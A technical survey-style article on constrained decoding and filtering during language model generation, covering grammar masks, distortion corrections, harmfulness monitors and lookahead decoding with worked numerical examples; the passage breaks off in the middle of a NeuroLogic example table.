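# Blocking false or unsafe text during generation: constrained decoding, lookahead and filters

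## How text is generated, and what a filter inside generation does

Filtering during generation is a family of methods for controlling a language model's text while the model is still writing it. The model produces text piece by piece, and between pieces another program can inspect the unfinished text, forbid certain continuations, or discard a passage and have the model rewrite it. Developers use such filters to keep computer code within the grammar of its programming language, to cut off harmful replies, and to reduce hallucination, which is the production of plausible statements that are false or that a given source does not support. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of text generation methods, distinguishes this kind of control from retraining a model and from rewording its instructions. The survey lists as an advantage that most such methods work on any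 model without changing it.

### From probabilities to text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, called the prefix, the model computes a probability for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The model produces only probabilities, and choosing a token from them is a separate step called decoding. For this reason, Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, objects to the common phrase that a model predicts the next best word.

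Suppose the prefix is "The capital of Australia is" and only six complete texts have a nonzero probability. The figures are illustrative. To keep the sums short, each phrase in the second column counts as one token. The table omits the quotation marks that the second text needs.

| First token | Next token | Probability of the whole text | True? | Contains "Sydney"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney (0.50) | full stop (0.60) | 0.30 | no | yes |
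| Sydney (0.50) | is a common mistake (0.30) | 0.15 | yes | yes |
| Sydney (0.50) | , not Canberra (0.10) | 0.05 | no | yes |
| Canberra (0.40) | full stop (0.90) | 0.36 | yes | no |
| Canberra (0.40) | , not Sydney (0.10) | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| a (0.10) | planned city (1.00) | 0.10 | yes | no |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it writes "Sydney" and then a full stop. This text is false and has a probability of 0.30, while "Canberra" with a full stop has 0.36. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text because that text may not begin with the most probable token.

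Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. Over many runs of the example, 35% of the texts would be false. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises "Sydney" from 0.50 to about 0.60. A more cautious setting therefore makes this particular error more frequent.

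Sampling from the full list risks picking an implausible token. Aboulalaâ puts the combined probability of these tokens at perhaps 3% per step, so a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the rest of the text builds on it. Chat systems therefore usually shorten the list before sampling. Top-p sampling, which Aboulalaâ describes as the default at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.9, and rescales those probabilities. In the example, it would drop "a" and so rule out a true sentence.

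Beam search follows several prefixes at once. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes how each step extends every current prefix by every possible token, adds up the log-probabilities and keeps only the highest-scoring few. In the example, a search that keeps two prefixes retains "Sydney" and "Canberra" after the first step and drops "a". After the second step, the two best texts are "Canberra" with a full stop at 0.36 and "Sydney" with a full stop at 0.30, and the search returns the first. Aboulalaâ writes that by 2026 developers had largely stopped using beam search for conversation, where it produces bland, repetitive text, but that it suits translation and summarising, where the input largely determines the output.

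Beam search ends on the true text here only because of the probabilities in this example. If the model had given the full stop after "Sydney" a probability of 0.80, the false text would have scored 0.40 and beam search would have chosen it. A high probability indicates that a text is typical of what people write, and no decoding procedure can make it a test of whether the text is correct.

### Adding a predicate

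A predicate is a yes-or-no test on a prefix, a sentence or a finished text. It may be an exact rule or a detector, which is a learned model whose score counts as a "no" beyond some threshold. For example, a crude rule might be that the word "Sydney" must not appear. A program can act on this rule in four ways.

A filter can mask a forbidden token by setting its probability to zero and rescaling the others. "Canberra" then rises to 0.80 and "a" to 0.20, and a further mask after "Canberra" removes ", not Sydney". This eliminates every false text, but also two true ones, which together held 0.19 of the 0.65 probability that the model gave to true texts. Rules about exact wording can also fail to block the text they are meant to stop. For a passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found that one version of the Llama model gave the original wording a probability of 14.3% and two nearly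 identical wordings 14.8% and 6.7%. Banning only the original would leave the other two available.

A filter can penalise a token, which lowers its probability without removing it. Cutting the probability of "Sydney" to a fifth of its value and rescaling leaves it at about 0.17, against 0.67 for "Canberra". Penalising suits detectors whose results are uncertain. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) penalises tokens this way when a detector gives a low probability that the source document supports the text so far.

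The filtering program can let the model continue writing, discard the text if it fails the check, and have the model try again from the beginning or, with backtracking, from an earlier point. Retrying requires sampling, because greedy decoding would produce the same text every time.

A filter can also stop the reply. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a monitor that scores each new token for harmfulness and ends the reply once the number of flagged tokens reaches a limit. Raising the limit increased the share of stopped replies that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful replies that were stopped from about 99% to 91%. In a system for factual answers, stopping the reply amounts to abstention. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a detector that runs during generation and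 lets the system decline to answer when the risk of a made-up name is high.

The timing of a check limits what it can do. Masks and penalties act on individual tokens before one is chosen. A table lookup can cover the whole vocabulary at every step, but a learned detector needs a separate run for each candidate token, so in practice it can cover only a few. A check at the end of each sentence has a complete statement to evaluate, but the sentence must be held back until the check finishes or withdrawn if it fails. A check on the finished text has all the evidence, but by then the reader has either waited for the whole reply or already read it. Stopping midway only partly solves this problem because, according to *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), some harmful text may reach the screen before the stop.

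The remaining option is to check possible future text. The program has the model complete the draft provisionally, tests the completion, and uses the result to judge the next token. Harary and colleagues object that this requires a full completion for each candidate token at each step. They also object that when a completion fails the test, the error may be in the provisional part, in which case the program penalizes a sound draft for an error the model might never make.

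### What a prefix can settle

Some rules can be definitively broken before the text is finished. If the word "Sydney" is banned, the ban has failed as soon as the word appears, because no continuation can remove it. In runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs while they run, such unfinished text is called a bad prefix. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a "safety property" as a rule whose every violation has a bad prefix; "safety" there has nothing to do with harmful content. Other rules can't be declared broken until the text ends. If a reply must mention side effects, a prefix can show that it has done so, but not that it has failed, because the mention may still come. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for holding AI agents to set procedures, makes the same division. It enforces "never do this" and "do this within so many steps" during the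 run, and checks "do this at some point" after the run ends.

A test for truth has hardly any bad prefixes in this strict sense, because nearly every false clause can be continued into a true sentence. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" looks false until the sentence goes on "is a common mistake". A filter that blocked only text that no continuation could make true would have to wait for the end of the sentence. The instructions for *VeriFact* (2025), a system that checks clinical text against patients' records, follow this logic and class a fragment such as "I ate a" as neither true nor false because it makes no full assertion.

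Even when a sentence is complete, the next one may retract it. This happens in long written-out reasoning, where a model works through many steps before it answers. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore label each step twice, once for whether the step itself introduces an error and once for whether the reasoning up to that point rests on one. On one model, their detectors of single false steps found only 31 to 34% of those in the first third of the reasoning, where a correction would save the most work, compared with more than 80% of those in the last third.

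Detectors that work inside a sentence have to guess how it will continue. Harary and colleagues count a prefix as supported if some sensible completion of it would be supported by the source. In their data, every prefix that reaches the end of the first unsupported detail counts as unsupported, even if the sentence goes on to correct itself. This simplification probably matters little in news summaries, where few sentences state an error in order to reject it.

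Detecting errors from a partial sentence is still hard. Harary and colleagues score detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors found. Given no more than the first third of a sentence, a detector trained on complete texts scored 4.9, and one also trained on prefixes scored 27.0.

Unfinished text can also make a detector too strict. Li and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter detector on complete replies. It correctly passed 93.3% of harmless replies when it judged them whole, but only 63.2% when it judged them repeatedly during generation. The share of harmful replies it caught rose from 92.3% to 98.4%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between training on whole texts and use on fragments. Repeated testing may also contribute, since a harmless reply has to pass a test at every token, while a harmful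 one is caught if it fails only a few.

### The restricted distribution

The ideal result of a filter has a simple definition. Take all the complete texts that the model could write, strike out those that fail the predicate, and rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. In the notation of Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, where P(w) is the model's probability for a text w and L is the set of texts that pass,

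P_L(w) = P(w) / (sum of P(w′) over all w′ in L), for every w in L.

This is the restricted distribution. It preserves the model's relative preferences among acceptable texts. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) states this formally as keeping the ratio between the probabilities of any two passing texts the same. With truth as the predicate, the probabilities of the passing texts in the example add up to 0.65. Dividing each by that total raises "Canberra" with a full stop from 0.36 to 0.55, "a planned city" from 0.10 to 0.15, "Sydney is a common mistake" from 0.15 to 0.23, and "Canberra, not Sydney" from 0.04 to 0.06.

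Rejection sampling produces exactly this distribution. The program draws a complete text from the model, keeps it if it passes and otherwise draws again. The average number of draws is one divided by the probability of passing, or about 1.5 in the example. Formal constraints can require far more. Parys and colleagues report that in many structured domains fewer than 1% of texts pass, so each usable text takes more than a hundred draws on average. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) adds that no fixed number of draws guarantees a usable text.

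A model can produce the same distribution token by token, without discarding anything. As *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes, this requires knowing, for each candidate token, the chance that the finished text will pass if that token is chosen. In the example, that chance is 0.30 after "Sydney" and 1 after the other two tokens. Multiplying the first-step probabilities by these chances gives 0.15, 0.40 and 0.10, and rescaling gives the correct first-step probabilities under the restricted distribution, which are 0.23, 0.62 and 0.15. With a real model nobody knows these chances exactly, so lookahead methods try to estimate them.

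### What the predicate tests for

"Acceptable" text can mean text that is faithful, factual or safe. Faithfulness is agreement with a given source, whether or not the source is true. Factuality is agreement with the world. Safety concerns the harm a text may do. A good score on one of these qualities is no evidence about the others. If a school essay names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a summary that repeats the error is faithful but false, and one that silently changes it to Canberra is factual but unfaithful. Correct instructions for making a poison may be factual and faithful to a chemistry textbook, but a safety filter should still block them.

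Tests for banned phrases and tests for truth also differ in how exact they can be. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask when a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. A program can do this for a list of banned phrases, in a number of steps no greater than the length of the text. No program can do it for truth in general if the model can produce any text, and the proof needs only sentences of arithmetic. The result concerns all possible outputs, and Amer and colleagues stress that it sets no minimum for the average error in ordinary use. A filter for truth can still be useful in practice, depending on how many mistakes it makes.

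### The arithmetic of an imperfect detector

Suppose that 20% of a model's draft sentences are false, and that a detector catches 70% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. Out of 100 drafts, 72 of the 80 true ones pass, and so do 6 of the 20 false ones. Of the 78 drafts that pass, 6 (7.7%) are therefore false. Of the 22 that are rejected, 8 (more than a third) are true.

If the program redraws each rejected sentence until one passes, a sentence takes 1/0.78, or about 1.3, draws on average, and a ten-sentence answer takes about 13. If it instead redraws the whole answer until all ten sentences pass, it generates about 12 complete answers, or 120 sentences, on average, because the chance that all ten pass is 0.78 to the tenth power, about 8.3%. Abandoning each answer at its first rejected sentence lowers the average to about 50 sentences, still roughly four times as many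 as redrawing sentences one by one.

On these assumptions, all three procedures give equally accurate answers. The filter cuts the rate of false sentences from 20% to 7.7%. This would raise the share of ten-sentence answers with no false sentence from about 11% to about 45%, so more than half would still contain at least one.

The calculations assume that each new draft has the same 20% chance of being false, regardless of earlier drafts, and that the detector's errors are also independent from draft to draft. The first assumption matters a great deal. Suppose instead that the model gets four sentences in five right on every draw and the fifth wrong on every draw, because it has the fact wrong. Redrawing the fifth sentence then produces only false versions until the detector misses one, so the final error rate is 20%, the same as without the filter. Real models fall between these two extremes.

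Deleting rejected sentences instead of redrawing them avoids this problem. In both cases, 7.7% of the remaining sentences are false, but deletion removes 22% of the drafts.

### Three costs

Redrawing text, generating provisional completions and calling a detector all take computing time, and holding text back for checking delays when the reader sees it. A simple mask adds little computation or delay by comparison, so it is the usual choice wherever a rule is exact enough to allow it.

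A second problem is distortion, the gap between the distribution of texts the filter produces and the restricted distribution. If the model in the example has already written "Sydney" and a mask then removes both false endings, the only ending left is "is a common mistake". The filter then produces only true texts, but it gives this one a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.23 in the restricted distribution.

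The third is lost content, which includes false rejections and abstention. A filter that blocks everything lets no falsehood through, so a low error rate alone is a poor measure of a filter's quality. Amer and colleagues add that the withheld text may be what the reader needed, such as a warning or a remedy. In the example, the ban on "Sydney" removes every false sentence, but also the only sentence that points out the mistake.

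## Grammar masks: blocking tokens that break a formal rule

A filter can enforce a formal grammar more exactly than almost any other kind of rule. A grammar defines which strings belong to a language such as C or JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. Existing parsers read such text from left to right and check it against the grammar. They can also determine whether unfinished text could still become valid, which is the information needed to build a mask.

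*Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2026) defines the mask by two rules. A token may follow a prefix if the result can be continued into a valid text. The end-of-text marker may follow only if the prefix is already a valid text.

### A JSON record, token by token

Suppose a program needs a record of a country and its capital, both written as strings. Before each token, the parser updates its state, which records the open brackets and quotation marks and the rules that could apply next. The filter works out the allowed tokens from that state and masks all the others. The decoder then picks a token as usual, and the cycle repeats. Ignoring spaces, the grammar permits the following:

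| Text so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| nothing | `{` |
| `{` | `"country"` |
| `{"country":` | an opening quotation mark |
| `{"country":"Australia` | more text, or a closing quotation mark |
| `{"country":"Australia"` | a comma |
| `{"country":"Australia","capital":"Sydney"` | `}` |
| `{"country":"Australia","capital":"Sydney"}` | the end of the text |

A grammar might require an opening brace where a chat model would be more likely to begin with "Sure, here is the record". If the brace has a probability of 0.20 and all other tokens share 0.80, masking the other tokens and rescaling raises the brace's probability to 1. The mask does almost nothing inside quotation marks, where the grammar accepts any string. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.50 and "Canberra" 0.40 as the capital of Australia, both probabilities stay the same.

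The finished record in the last row is valid JSON with the right fields and types, but it is false. The grammar constrains only the value's form. Blocking "Sydney" requires a different predicate, such as a mask built from a knowledge graph.

A model's tokens rarely match the units of a grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the expression `(bvand s t)`, which combines two strings of bits. After `(bv`, the parser does not yet have a complete operator, but the lexer, a component that tracks single characters, has already narrowed the operator to `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`. The mask can therefore permit "a", "l" or "o" and block "x".

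A correct mask guarantees that any text the model finishes will fit the grammar, but not that the model will finish. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on school mathematics problems, which they solved in JSON under a mask, with a limit of 600 tokens for the reasoning. For eight of the models, 97 to 100% of the outputs were readable as JSON. For the ninth, only 88.4% were, probably because some outputs hit the limit before the closing brace.

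Masking did not slow generation in a test by Özgü and colleagues. The same model took an average of 2.97 seconds per text with a masking tool called Syncode and 3.40 seconds without it, probably because the masked texts were shorter.

### How masking distorts the probabilities

A mask tests whether a valid completion exists and ignores how likely the model is to write it. To see the effect, take a valid text w of n tokens, and let Z_i be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step i, before rescaling. The mask divides the probability of each token by its Z_i, so it produces the text with probability

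Q(w) = P(w) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n).

The restricted distribution instead divides every valid text's P(w) by P(L), the probability that an unfiltered text passes. The ratio of the two is the distortion:

Q(w) / P_L(w) = P(L) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n).

Masking causes no distortion if the product of the Z_i is the same for all valid texts. Otherwise it favours texts with a small product, where the mask removed the most probability along the way. These texts have openings that the model would usually have continued into something invalid.

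Özgü and colleagues give a small example. A model writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar accepts 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. The probability P(L) that the model writes one of these 17 valid strings is 17/32, and the restricted distribution gives each of them probability 1/17.

Under a mask, the first bit may be 0 or 1, because each can begin a valid string. Z_1 is therefore 1, and the model writes 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask removes the 1 at each of the four remaining steps, so Z_2 to Z_5 are each 1/2 and their product is 1/16. The probability of 00000 is then (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2, which is 8.5 times the correct 1/17. The mask removes no tokens after a 1, so each string that begins with 1 keeps its probability of 1/32, a little over half of the correct 1/17.

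The same thing happens in real code. In an example from Li and colleagues, who developed AdapTrack, a programmer wants the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the PyTorch library, where `linalg.matrix_rank` has replaced the old function `matrix_rank`. The model gives the old name a probability of 57.44%, the new one 19.21%, and `matrix_power`, which does something else, 0.20%. The mask allows `matrix` because `matrix_power` begins that way, and then blocks `rank`. As a result, the wrong function ends up with 57.70% and the right one with 20.12%. Under the restricted distribution, the right one would have at least 45%, because removing the old name leaves at most 42.56% of the original probability for all the valid names.

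Greedy decoding can have the same problem. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model's most probable next words, "great" and "huge", are outside the grammar. The decoder picks the most probable permitted word, "real", and continues to "real disaster", although the grammar also allowed "major success".

### Correcting the distortion

One correction, described in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a general technique for reaching a target distribution through many small random changes. The program starts with a masked text w. It cuts the text at a random point, has the model write a new ending under the mask, and replaces w with the new text w′ with probability

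min(1, [P(w′) × q(w | w′)] / [P(w) × q(w′ | w)]),

where q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ when the current text is w. Dividing by it counteracts the mask, because a text that the mask proposes too often becomes harder to accept. The unknown P(L) cancels out.

In the five-bit example, the variant that always rewrites the whole string accepts a proposed move from 10110 to 00000 with probability (1/32 × 1/32) / (1/32 × 1/2) = 1/16, and always accepts the reverse move. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.50 to 0.27 after one step, 0.07 after five and 0.059, almost exactly 1/17, after ten.

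On formal-language tasks, ten steps cut the divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with plain masking. They require up to ten further generations per text. The extra work helps when variety matters. In one experiment, a program that searches for software bugs started from 100 model-written test files for the SQLite database engine. It reached 33.7% of the engine's code branches with corrected files and 28.3% with files produced by masking alone.

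AdapTrack corrects the text while the model is writing it. Whenever the mask removes probability, the program lowers its estimate of how promising the earlier tokens were, then randomly keeps them or backtracks. In the five-bit example, it keeps an initial 0 with probability 2/3 after the first blocked 1, then with probabilities 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17 after the next three. The probability of 00000 is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 1/17. In the PyTorch example, the program keeps `matrix` less than 1% of the time.

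Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on 419 TensorFlow functions that had moved to longer names. When the new names were valid, one seven-billion-parameter model wrote the right call in 7.2% of cases without a filter, 18.4% with a mask and 54.9% with AdapTrack. On real GitHub code that uses such functions, the figures were 21.7%, 35.6% and 49.3%. AdapTrack ran the model an average of 20% more often than plain masking when the old names were valid, and 60% more often when the new ones were. Distortion is especially severe with renamed functions, while on two general programming benchmarks AdapTrack raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by only 0.6 to 5 percentage points over masking.

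Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated generation and backtracking by estimating, for each candidate token, the chance that the finished text will be valid. In the five-bit example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the corrected first-step probabilities are 1/17 and 16/17. For real grammars, they estimate the chance with a small statistical model that uses the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. They train the model on 1,000 unfiltered texts per grammar, labelling every step by whether the finished text was valid. Fitting the model takes at most five minutes.

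On 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, the simpler version of this estimator lowered the average divergence from 0.165 under masking to 0.038, and it came closer to the target than masking on 12 of them. It took an average of 2.52 seconds per text, slightly less than masking alone. On four database queries, divergence fell for three but rose from 0.251 to 0.375 for the only one that joined two tables. The estimator uses a summary of the prefix, so it can miss details that affect what the model will write next. Özgü and colleagues also timed the Monte Carlo method and found it 2.4 to 20 times slower per valid text than their own method. The papers define divergence differently, so their improvement factors are not comparable.

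Another option is to train the model for the grammar. Tuccio and colleagues reward outputs that are probable given the input and that allow the input to be reconstructed. On three tasks, this raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over greedy masked decoding, with no extra computation during generation. The method requires access to the model's weights, and because it trains for useful output, the model's distribution may differ from the restricted distribution.

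The three methods that leave the model unchanged restore its own relative probabilities among valid texts. They would change nothing in the JSON record, since the grammar accepts both "Sydney" and "Canberra" and the model gives "Sydney" the higher probability.

### Do masks harm reasoning?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues reported that models reason worse when they must answer in a structured format such as JSON. According to Hammal and colleagues' summary, the loss grew when a grammar mask enforced the format, which is a separate change from asking for it. Nguyen and colleagues instead attribute most of the reported loss to comparisons that used unequal prompts and output formats.

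Their argument begins with an inequality. Fix the prompt x and the reasoning R that the model has already written, and let Y* be the correct answer, T tokens long. If the mask admits Y*, its probability under the mask is

P_C(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z_1 × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y* | x, R),

because no Z_i is greater than 1. Masking therefore cannot lower the probability of the correct answer, and raises it if the mask removes anything on the way to that answer.

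This is consistent with distortion, because the mask never lowers the probability of a valid text but can raise the probability of wrong ones far more than that of the right one. In the PyTorch example, the right function rose from 19.21% to 20.12%, as the inequality requires, while `matrix_power` rose from 0.20% to 57.70%. The inequality compares masking with using no filter, where an invalid answer counts as a failure, so it does not show that masking is as good as redrawing until a valid text appears.

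The inequality also assumes that the mask acts only on the final answer. A mask that acts earlier can change the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that this can help or hurt. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy on mathematics generally improved, but one model did 6.6% worse on competition problems.

Their main experiments vary the mask while keeping the prompt and format constant. In one task, the model must take the last letter of each of four names and join them. A format mask requires JSON but allows any string as the answer. A validity mask also requires the answer to be exactly four letters. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

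| Model | Where the model reasons | No mask | Format mask | Format and validity mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | inside JSON | 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama3-8B | in free text first | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | inside JSON | 0 | 35.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | in free text first | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | inside JSON | 90.4 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | in free text first | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

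Masks do not lower accuracy in any row. The format makes a large difference to the smaller models whether or not a mask enforces it. With both masks on, Llama3-8B scores 2.0% when it reasons inside JSON and 71.0% when it reasons in free text. Small models therefore do lose accuracy when they have to do all their work in JSON, as Tam and colleagues observed, but these results do not support blaming the mask.

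The zeros in the table exaggerate the benefit of masking. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the model wraps its JSON in a code block, even though many programs would accept it. Models that already write clean JSON allow a fairer test. On a harder version of the task with eight names, two such models produced readable JSON every time without a mask. Adding the format mask raised the accuracy of one from 15.3% to 15.8% and left the other at 34.4%.

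The largest gain from a validity mask was for Llama3-8B, which rose from 53.6% to 71.0%. Nguyen and colleagues highlight this as a 17.4% gain, meaning percentage points. In one of their examples, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". With the four-letter rule, it answered "oyaa". In arithmetic, the mask mostly turned answers such as 28.00 into the 28 that the scoring required. Such gains come from helping models write down answers they had already found, not from better reasoning.

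If the mask excludes the correct answer, the inequality no longer applies and the probability of that answer falls to zero. Neither further sampling nor the corrections for distortion can recover it, because both choose only among texts that the mask admits. The model instead writes something else that looks just as well formed. A design oversight can cause this. For example, if a record requires a whole number for a city's population, the model cannot answer "unknown" and has to make up a figure when it lacks the correct one.

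A checker that rejects some correct programs has the same effect. Li and colleagues used a type checker, which tests whether a program combines its data in permitted ways, as a mask on a set of short programming tasks. With greedy decoding, the share of tasks solved fell from 56.7% to 52.1% for one model and from 48.7% to 45.9% for another. They attribute the fall to the checker's limitations. A checker that accepted every correct program could not have caused it, because greedy decoding would have made the same choices with the mask on every task the model solved without it.

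Offering substitutes recovers part of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues had models classify film reviews, banned the words "Positive" and "Negative" as answers, and allowed ten near-synonyms such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". The best model's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%.

Both research groups recommend letting the model reason freely and masking only the final answer. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, this added fewer than 15 tokens. Hammal and colleagues report that it made answers reliably readable on five question-answering datasets without lowering accuracy. The mask doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, however. In one of their examples, a model's reasoning breaks off at "Since John has 54 candies and", and the mask then makes it write "The answer is: 21." This answer happens to be correct, but a wrong one would have looked the same.

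### From grammar to program behaviour

A mask can also enforce rules about what a program will do when it runs. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, apply this idea to C, in which grammatically valid code can crash or behave unpredictably. One of their examples is an unfinished function that receives a number called `num` and contains these two statements:

`int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;`

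The grammar accepts both. However, `malloc`, which requests memory, may fail and return a null pointer, an address the program must not use. `num` may also be zero. No later code can undo either error, so the text is a bad prefix in the strict sense.

AGDecode finds such prefixes by translating the unfinished program into logical formulas, with placeholders for the parts still to come. A solver, which is a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, then tests whether some completion would obey the rules on every possible run. Maghera and colleagues enforced three rules: no use of null pointers, no division by zero and no reading of variables that have no value yet. In one generated program, the model first wrote `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the array pointer `arr` is null, and could then read from the array. When the researchers deleted that line, the filter blocked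 the bracket that begins the read.

Unlike a parser, a solver may fail to return a result in a reasonable time. When this happens, AGDecode can run in conservative mode and reject the token, which preserves the guarantee but causes false rejections. In speculative mode, it accepts the token provisionally and relies on a later check of the longer text.

Maghera and colleagues tested the speculative mode on 77 programming tasks with a 13-billion-parameter model at three temperatures, which took 11,804 checks. Between 22% and 25% of the checks reached the five-second limit. The solver rejected bad prefixes in a median of one or two milliseconds but took a median of 1.1 to 2.0 seconds to approve good ones. The timeouts alone added about a minute of waiting per program.

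The delay depends more on what is half-written than on the program's length. After `arr[i`, the `i` may be a complete variable, the start of a longer name or the first part of a calculation, and the solver has to check all of these. Completing the statement rules out most of the possibilities, so Maghera and colleagues suggest checking at the end of each statement instead of after every token.

Backtracking becomes necessary when a check runs only after several provisional tokens. If the check fails, any of those tokens may be the cause, and masking the next token cannot fix the error. Returning to the last approved prefix would remove the error, but also any correct code written since. Maghera and colleagues proposed backtracking but had not implemented it, and they called its absence a severe limitation.

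Some prefixes need backtracking even though they have passed every check so far. After writing the `*` that begins a use of a pointer, the model has to name a pointer known to be safe. If the only pointer it is likely to name is still unchecked, the generation almost always fails, because the code that checks the pointer should have come before the `*`. Maghera and colleagues describe such cases but do not report what share of the finished programs was safe or correct, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

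## Lookahead: NeuroLogic A*esque decoding and its successors

If a program starts to use a pointer before checking it, the error begins while the unfinished text still passes every test. Ordinary prose has the same problem when a rule requires something instead of forbidding it. Suppose a sentence must contain the word "snow". A mask has nothing to remove until the text reaches its length limit, because the word could still come. By then the model may have written half a sentence about a beach holiday, where "snow" is very unlikely, and the decoder must either leave the word out or force it in where it does not fit.

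Lookahead methods are designed to prevent this. Before choosing a token, they estimate how likely the rest of the text is to satisfy the rule.

### Why the hardest word comes last

Grid beam search, a widely used method for including required words, doesn't use such an estimate. It groups prefixes by how many required words are still missing and keeps the most probable few in each group. The output eventually includes every required word, but prefixes that contain different required words can fall in the same group, and the search tends to keep those that contain only the common ones.

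*Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) illustrates this with four required tokens, a, b, c and d, ordered from most to least common. The most probable complete text is "dcba". A search that keeps three prefixes per group retains a, b and c after the first token and drops d because its probability is low. The search can then no longer find "dcba", and it leaves d until last.

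The first experiment measured the effect on 1,000 sets of five random English words, which a small model had to work into one-sentence stories. The correlation between a word's frequency and its place in the order was −0.10, so common words came slightly earlier. With sets of related words and a larger model, it was −0.28. A slower method, which keeps a separate group for every combination of words already used, showed no significant correlation in the first experiment. However, it needs 32 groups for five words, while grid beam search needs six.

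The remedy subtracts a penalty from each prefix's log-probability for the required words it still lacks, estimated from those words' average probabilities. Suppose the output must contain "dog", with an average probability of 0.01, and "javelin", with 0.0001. The penalties for lacking them are 4.6 and 9.2. If a prefix containing only "dog" has a log-probability of −10 and one containing only "javelin" has −13, plain grid beam search ranks the first higher. With the penalties, their scores are −19.2 and −17.6, so the second ranks higher.

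In the experiment with random words, the correction removed the significant correlation and made the texts about 1.4 times as probable (geometric mean). The slower method's texts were about 11 times as probable as those from grid beam search. However, they took 47 seconds each, compared with 21 for grid beam search and 22 for the corrected version. The correction ignores context, so it treats "javelin" the same way in a sentence about athletics as in one about cooking.

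### How NeuroLogic scores a candidate

*NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) takes context into account by having the model write a short provisional continuation for each candidate. The name refers to A\* search, a route-finding algorithm that ranks partial routes by the distance travelled plus an estimate of the distance left. A\* is guaranteed to find the best route if the estimate is suitable, but the text version has no such guarantee because it keeps only a few prefixes and its estimates can be too high or too low.

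The user states the constraints as a list of clauses, all of which the text must satisfy. Each clause is a set of alternatives, and each alternative requires or bans a phrase. For example, a sentence might have to satisfy

("snow") and ("car" or "cars") and (not "ice").

At each step, the decoder extends every current prefix by every possible token. It removes candidates that violate a constraint, groups the others to keep them varied, and selects high-scoring candidates from each group. The score has three parts:

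score = log P(text so far) + λ₁ × (share of a required phrase already written) + λ₂ × log(estimated probability of a required phrase in the lookahead).

The second part comes from an earlier version called NeuroLogic. If the text must contain "apple tree" and currently ends in "apple", half of the phrase is in place. NeuroLogic A*esque adds the third part. The model continues the candidate for a few tokens, and at each position the program reads the probability the model gives to a missing phrase. The program uses the highest of these probabilities and discards the continuation, which does not have to contain the phrase.

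Lu and colleagues tried four ways of generating the continuation. Greedy lookahead follows a single path, beam lookahead returns several probable continuations, and sampled lookahead draws several at random. When there are several continuations, the program uses the one with the highest estimate. Soft lookahead feeds the model a weighted blend of possible tokens at each position instead of a single token.

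### One step by hand

Lu and colleagues give an example in which "summer" is the more probable next word but "winter" makes the required word "snow" more likely to appear later. The figures below are illustrative. The text so far is "We drove home in the", and the lookahead is three tokens long.

| Candidate | Probability | Probability of "snow" at the next three positions | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
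| summer | 0.40 | 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| winter | 0.25 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.05 |

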